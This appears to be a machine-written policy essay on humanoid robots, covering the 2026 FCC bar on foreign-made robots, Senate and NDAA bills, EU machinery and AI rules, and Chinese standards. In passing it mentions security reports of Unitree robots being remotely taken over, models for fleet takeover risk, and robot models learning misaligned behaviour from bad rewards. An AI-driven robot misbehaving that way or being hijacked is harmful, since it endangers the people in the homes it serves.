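Sandberg accepts that the approach works less well for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are hard to predict. Even experts can misjudge much narrower work. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's research on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber.

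Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, find that governments and funders can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives. The strategy requires both abilities. Slowing down dangerous technologies is probably the harder part of the strategy because it requires coordination, which may be difficult to achieve according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022).

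For humanoids, the best protective projects to fund are probably those with one narrow use. An attacker would gain little from data on how humanoids injure crash-test dummies, or from a stop command that can only make a robot put down its load and sit. Research that improves general vision or dexterity would also prevent some accidents, but calling it safety research would be misleading.

### Who gains and who bears the risk?

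An expected-value total counts a dollar the same regardless of who gains or loses it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the benefits of a new technology are usually immediate and go to particular people, while the harms tend to come later and fall on the public. The people with the most to gain therefore have the money and the incentive to argue for unrestricted use.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that robot makers receive $20 billion of the $50 billion in yearly benefits, and that a catastrophe would cost them at most $100 billion before they went bankrupt. For them, free use is worth

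20 − 100p

which is positive until p reaches 20%. For society as a whole, free use stops being worthwhile at 2.5%. Between those figures, perfectly rational makers would go on selling robots that do more harm than good on average. Acemoglu and Lensman find more generally that when companies don't bear all the damage from a technology, they don't adopt it at the best rate for society.

Guerreiro and colleagues argue that the textbook remedy, a tax equal to the expected harm, falls short here because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them expects. This is one reason they prefer testing before release.

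Patients are a hard case because they face both large benefits and large risks. An old woman in a flat could gain more from a humanoid than almost anyone, but she is also the person it is most likely to fall on. If she understands the danger and wants the robot anyway, there is a good case for letting her have it. But her neighbour never agreed to live next to a machine that a stranger might hijack, and he may get nothing from it. It seems fair to set stricter limits on risks to other people than on those the owner has accepted for herself. Her consent means much less, though, if the local care agency has closed and her only alternative to the robot is no help.

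## What have governments chosen so far?

American policy on humanoids depends mostly on where a robot comes from. China pays companies to develop robots and is writing standards for them, while the European Union regulates machines and AI systems regardless of who makes them. None of the three seems to limit how many abilities a home robot may combine, which worries Vermeer and colleagues most.

### The American bar on foreign robots

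On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. The list covers equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the country, and devices on the list can't get it. New foreign models of humanoids and robot dogs therefore can't enter the American market unless the Pentagon exempts them.

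The FCC relied on other agencies to assess the risk. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), it can change the list only at the direction of national security authorities. A group of agencies convened by the White House sent its findings on 27 July, and the FCC acted the next day. In its formal notice, the FCC (2026) passes on two reasons: relying on foreign robots could leave the country short of supplies, and attackers could use networked robots to watch Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

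According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026), the bar applies to a machine that moves on the ground, works at a distance from its operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. The machine must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception or data collection. A 40 kg humanoid meets these tests, as do most robot vacuums. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that the FCC confirmed only in later guidance that vacuums and lawn mowers are covered.

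The definition leaves out cars, trains, underwater vehicles, fixed factory arms and drones, though the FCC had already barred new foreign drones in December 2025. It also leaves out anything US regulators class as a medical device, including mobility aids. A foreign machine that helps patients walk could therefore still reach American hospitals, but a general-purpose humanoid that can also help patients walk probably couldn't.

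"Foreign-produced" covers more than the word suggests. To count as domestic, a robot must be made in the United States, and American components must account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Suppose a company in Ohio builds a humanoid from $30,000 worth of parts, $12,000 of which it imports. The domestic share is

(30,000 − 12,000) / 30,000 = 60%

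so the robot is foreign-produced, even though American workers built it in Ohio. To pass, the company would have to cut its imported parts to less than $10,500 now and less than $7,500 in 2029. That could be difficult for humanoid makers, because so much of the supply chain for motors and gears is in China.

### The evidence behind the bar, and the robots it leaves in place

The security agencies cited three published security reports, according to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026). One describes how a researcher could access the cameras, microphones and floor plans of thousands of household robots. In another, Makris and Finisterre took over four Unitree models from within wireless range. The third concerns the Go1, an older Unitree robot dog that anyone with the right digital key could control through an online service.

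These flaws justify concern about takeover. But all five named models come from one Chinese company, Unitree, while the bar covers robots from every foreign country, including Japan, South Korea and Germany, as the news site Ars Technica notes in a report reposted by SoylentNews (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes the bar as formally neutral between countries but widely understood to be aimed at China.

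The bar also applies only to new models. Owners can keep their robots, and shops can keep selling any model that the FCC authorised before 28 July. Americans can still buy the Unitree models that Makris and Finisterre hacked if the FCC had authorised them by then, but not a later model that may be safer.

The FCC allows software updates that fix security flaws or keep a robot compatible with other systems, under a waiver that lasts until at least 1 January 2029. This seems the right choice, because blocking updates would leave known flaws in robots already in people's homes, and criminals can exploit those flaws today. But updates are also the easiest way for a manufacturer, or a government that controls it, to change a whole fleet, so the ban leaves the most worrying route to a mass takeover open for every robot already sold.

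Changing the hardware is harder. *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that in October the FCC granted its first waiver for hardware changes to an existing robot. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* mentions a waiver for Intel's foreign-made factory robots, which seems to be the same one. A manufacturer that wanted to replace an insecure radio chip in a robot already on sale might need a similar waiver.

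In October the FCC also began blocking some devices because of the chips inside them, wherever the devices were assembled. According to the Wiley alert, this rule covers only components from companies named on the Covered List. The entry for robots doesn't list any companies, so the rule wouldn't stop an American manufacturer from using a Unitree circuit board, though the board would count against the 65% threshold.

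### Who gets an exemption?

A manufacturer can ask the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, for a "Conditional Approval". To apply, the manufacturer must describe its ownership and supply chain and submit a plan for moving production to the United States. Applications close on 1 January 2028.

By late October, seven companies had approvals for robots. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026) describes the first two, for the Swedish mower maker Husqvarna and for ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse transport robots. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) adds a South Korean firm and four American ones, including a Californian maker of floor cleaners. More than half of the companies are American, which shows that the 65% rule affects domestic firms too.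 None is Chinese, and neither account mentions a humanoid.

The first two approvals have no end date, but each lasts only as long as the company keeps to its production plan and its products pass updated vetting. According to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026), the Pentagon considers security risk and supply-chain resilience as well as the promise to manufacture in America. The promise makes sense as a way to protect supplies, but it does much less against hackers, because moving a factory to America doesn't fix security flaws in a robot's Bluetooth.

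### China's reply and the analysts' doubts

China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies, and promised "all measures necessary" to defend them. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said protectionism would hurt American companies and consumers.

Outside analysts also doubt that the bar will slow China's industry much. Kangyuxiao Li of the research firm Morningstar told Chan that the bar removes an important future market for Chinese makers and shields American developers from cheaper rivals, but that China's manufacturing base and other export markets are large enough to keep its industry growing. Chinese customers bought about 78% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, so Chinese makers don't yet depend on the United States.

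American researchers may lose more. Laboratories use Unitree's humanoids because they are cheap, including for experiments in robot surgery, according to the Ars Technica report. In June, Nvidia announced a humanoid reference design that uses a Unitree body, and Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, warned that the ban could interfere with such partnerships. If some American laboratories can no longer afford a humanoid, fewer people will look for flaws in the robots.

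Supporters of the bar mostly argue that it benefits American industry. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* calls it primarily a security measure but welcomes the "protected commercial market" it creates. The foundation thinks the government acted before foreign robots became as hard to remove from homes and factories as foreign telecoms equipment was from phone networks. This is Collingridge's argument for acting early, and it is a good one for a technology few Americans own yet. The FCC also published statements of support. In one, Brendan Schulman praised the help for domestic robotics. He runs policy at Boston Dynamics, which competes with the companies being shut out.

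### Bills in Congress and the Pentagon's list

The bar doesn't affect purchases or use by the federal government, so a federal office could in principle still use a Chinese humanoid that an American family couldn't buy.

The U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) would close much of that gap. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, introduced the bill in March 2026. It would stop federal agencies from buying ground robots made or assembled by companies that are from countries such as China and Russia, or that those countries' governments control. A year after becoming law, it would also stop agencies from operating such robots, hiring contractors who use them in agency work, or letting grant money pay for them. A university could then no longer use its Unitree robot in any federally funded project.

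Under the bill, the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State and Justice could claim exemptions if they showed that using the robot was in the national interest. In addition, either the robot's only purpose must be a listed one, such as security research or counter-terrorism, or the robot must no longer be able to exchange data with a covered company and must pose no cybersecurity risk. The data condition is notable because it depends on what the robot can do. Schools might also be able to use robots disconnected from their makers safely if the Defense Department can.

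No vote on the bill seems to have been reported by early December 2026. Another Senate bill, apparently the Humanoid ROBOT Act, concerns the security risk from humanoids made in certain countries. It was introduced on 20 November 2025 (The Lobby News, 2025) and had no recorded votes by April 2026.

Similar measures have a better chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. On 22 July the House of Representatives passed a version whose Section 163 would bar the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to "foreign adversaries", according to Chen's *US eyes ban Chinese humanoid robots US China tech rivalry intensifies*. The House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House Passed NDAA* (2026) adds that the Pentagon would have to start deciding whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide. The FCC's action six days later made part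 of that decision unnecessary.

A similar ban, on federal purchases of Chinese drones, became law in December 2023 as part of the defence bill, according to NTD's *Senators Move to Ban Chinese Robots From Federal Government Use*. But the House and Senate still have to agree on the final text of this year's bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that the text could appear within days, and it wasn't yet clear whether Section 163 had survived.

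The Pentagon has separately put Unitree on a list of companies that it says have ties to the Chinese military or help it. Beijing rejects the claim. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own contracts, so it doesn't prevent private customers from buying Unitree robots. It addresses the worry that civilian sales fund military technology, but not how any particular robot behaves.

### Tariffs and a voluntary accord

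The United States doesn't seem to have published a national robotics strategy, but its trade policy is beginning to resemble one. In a proclamation dated 28 October, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (White House, 2026), President Trump found that these imports threaten national security. He ordered negotiations with trading partners but imposed no tariffs for now. Officials must report back by about 26 April 2027, after which he could impose tariffs or quotas, or pay companies to build factories.

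The argument for the benefits of robots here is about production and defence. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026) lists the findings behind it: nearly all modern American weapons systems depend on robotics or industrial machinery, the country imports most types of this equipment, and domestic production falls short of what security requires. Neither the law firm's summary nor the FCC's notice discusses how robots might help frail people.

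Tariffs could also delay the benefits. A 25% tariff, if buyers paid all of it, would lengthen a robot's payback time from four years to five. The administration seems aware of the problem. Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) notes that the administration had given some industrial robots and components relief from its steel and aluminium tariffs earlier in the year.

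The one recent federal measure aimed at the AI itself is voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House under which the companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Google and Nvidia both develop models for robots, so better auditing at those companies might catch some misalignment before it reaches a robot. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and specialised humanoid makers such as Figure AI and Unitree didn't sign it.

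### China: support first, standards alongside

China's government treats humanoids mainly as an industry to build. In November 2023 its industry ministry called for mass production by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027. It also wanted to encourage uses such as medical care and housework. In March 2025 the premier's annual report to parliament mentioned embodied AI for the first time. Subsidies have helped companies such as Unitree keep prices low.

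This support has probably produced robots faster than uses for them. Most Chinese deployments are still small trials, and in November 2025 the country's main planning agency warned of a possible bubble, with more than 150 companies making humanoids. Cheap robots could bring the benefits for care and factories sooner, but also the risk that one shared flaw affects a very large fleet.

The draft reported by Xinhua proposes at least 100 standards, which cover some of the dangers. It would give every robot a unique identifier, which could help investigators trace misuse and help a government track who owns which robot. An identifier is more useful against misuse by citizens than against misuse by the state, and Chinese police forces already buy robots.

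China also has rules for AI services that imitate human personality, in force since 15 July 2026. As the date approached, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable customised humanlike agents, according to the South China Morning Post. A December 2025 draft of the rules required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, have a person take over when a user threatened suicide, and encourage elderly users to name an emergency contact.

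A care robot that chats with a lonely man could plausibly fall under such rules, which address emotional dependence more directly than anything in American federal law. They cover what a system says to him, while robot standards, many of which don't exist yet, would cover whether it can lift him safely.

### The European Union: one robot, two laws

The EU has two laws that cover humanoid robots sold there, one for the machine and one for the AI it contains. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals with whether the machine can injure someone, while the AI Act deals with what AI systems do and how dangerous their uses are.

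The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect a robot's safety functions against accidental and deliberate tampering. If a machine-learning component performs a safety function and its behaviour can evolve, an independent body has to assess it. This could apply to software that detects a toddler and stops the robot's arm. However, a manufacturer might argue that a model doesn't evolve if it stops learning before it leaves the factory. Whether that argument holds will matter a great deal for vision-language-action models.

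The EU's AI Act already bans some practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm. Its stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems, whose providers have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A humanoid's safety software would most naturally fall into the second group.

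For just over 18 months, then, manufacturers will have to meet the new machinery rules but not the AI Act's high-risk duties. The European Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. That is reasonable, because a duty that nobody knows how to meet mostly produces paperwork. The amendment was also meant to spare manufacturers from having to comply with two laws for the same machine. But the first humanoids may enter European homes during the delay, and misjudgement is the danger it leaves people least protected against.

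Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closer to solving the problem that worried the FCC. It requires manufacturers inside and outside Europe to design connected products, including robots, securely and to supply security updates. Its main duties apply from December 2027, but since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Such a law would make it harder for a company to justify cutting off the people who found flaws in its products, as Unitree did in 2025.

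These laws leave some large gaps. The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't prevent a European army from arming a humanoid. Talks on autonomous weapons are separate. The ISO standard for robots that can fall over isn't due until about May 2028.

### Britain and Japan

Britain has no general AI law. The government's September 2026 update on its AI policy listed no bill on the most advanced models, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill. Britain does have narrower rules that would affect household robots. Since April 2024, makers of connected consumer products have had to avoid easily guessed default passwords and say how long they will provide security updates. The password rule protects household robots from attackers who guess default passwords, but probably not from someone who breaks into the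 manufacturer's servers.

Japan has concentrated on getting the benefits of robots. It subsidised them for a particular use, in nursing homes, and the subsidies also let economists measure the robots' effects. A government that wanted to know whether humanoids help could subsidise a trial in the same way.

### Does a ban by origin make takeover less likely?

A ban by origin can reduce the risk of takeover, but only part of it. Roughly,

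yearly chance that someone takes over a fleet = chance of a break-in + chance that a hostile government compels the maker

Suppose, using invented numbers, that any manufacturer has a 2% chance of a break-in, and that Chinese manufacturers have a further 1% chance of receiving an order from their government that would harm American customers. The risk is then about 3% for a Chinese fleet and 2% for an American or German one. Replacing Chinese robots with American ones would cut the risk by a third, but replacing German robots with American ones would not change it.

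The result also depends on who replaces the banned company. If an American newcomer rushed its product and had a 4% chance of a break-in, the ban would make customers less safe. Nationality is a poor guide to the risk of a break-in. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues criticised the Chinese-made G1, but still rated its security above that of other commercial robots they had seen. A protected market could also leave fewer manufacturers, each with a larger share of the robots, so a single flaw would affect more homes.

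The strongest reasons for the ban are the risks of spying and of orders from a hostile state, because no security test can show what a government will demand in the future. A wealthy country that expects a serious conflict with China has good reason not to use robots that Beijing could redirect in its power stations. This argument supports banning Chinese robots from sensitive places much better than it supports banning Japanese robot vacuum cleaners.

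The ban does almost nothing directly against misalignment. A robot's model learns its behavior from data and rewards, which can be just as bad in California as in Hangzhou. An American manufacturer could also build its robot around a Chinese open-source model, though Chan reports that the US government is considering controls on such models too. The ban doesn't prevent accidents either, since a falling 60 kg robot releases the same energy wherever it was built. It may reduce injuries for a while because fewer people can afford a humanoid, but it would also reduce the benefits in roughly the same proportion.

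### Origin, capability or use?

Most of the measures combine several tests, but each relies mainly on one of them.

| What the rule depends on | Example | What it handles best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | FCC bar | Orders from a foreign government | Flaws and bad judgement in domestic robots |
| Capability | EU checks on safety functions that learn | Accidents and misjudgement | Harmful orders from the owner |
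| Use | AI Act duties for hiring and policing | Abuse in sensitive settings | A robot that moves to a different job |

The FCC's definition includes capability tests, but the thresholds are so low that a robot vacuum and a full-sized humanoid fall under the same rule. Vermeer and colleagues recommended nearly the opposite, with stricter rules for more capable robots and more sensitive places. The Senate bill is somewhat closer to their approach because it focuses on the government's own robots.

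A rule based on origin is fairly easy to check, which probably explains some of its appeal to governments. Customs officers can ask for the bill of materials, whereas measuring a robot's judgement is an unsolved problem. Governments could sensibly restrict robots by origin at military bases and power stations, and by physical capability in homes, where the main danger is that a robot hurts someone by mistake.

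### What is still missing?

Perlo and colleagues (2025) sort the risks of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social ones, and look for gaps in American, European and British policy. Several laws have changed since then. The table applies the same four categories to policy as of early December 2026 and adds China.

| Risk | Recent or coming measures | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | No compulsory test of how a walking robot falls or lifts people |
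| Informational | FCC bar; European and British security rules | Few rules written for cameras that follow people around a home |
| Economic | Chinese subsidies; possible US tariffs and investment incentives | No plan specifically for workers whom humanoids displace |
| Social | Chinese rules on human-like AI; EU ban on harmful manipulation | No rule on when a police robot should refuse an order |

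Perlo and colleagues also wanted clearer rules on liability, and the EU has moved furthest on this. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A court can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect too difficult for the injured person to prove. This presumption should help someone hurt by a robot whose body, model and last instruction came from three different parties, and it would also give the manufacturer a stronger financial reason to fit the $60 wrist brake.

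The economic gap is the widest. Governments have spent money and political effort on deciding which country will make the robots, and much less on the carers and warehouse workers who might lose their jobs to them, whether the robots are American or Chinese.
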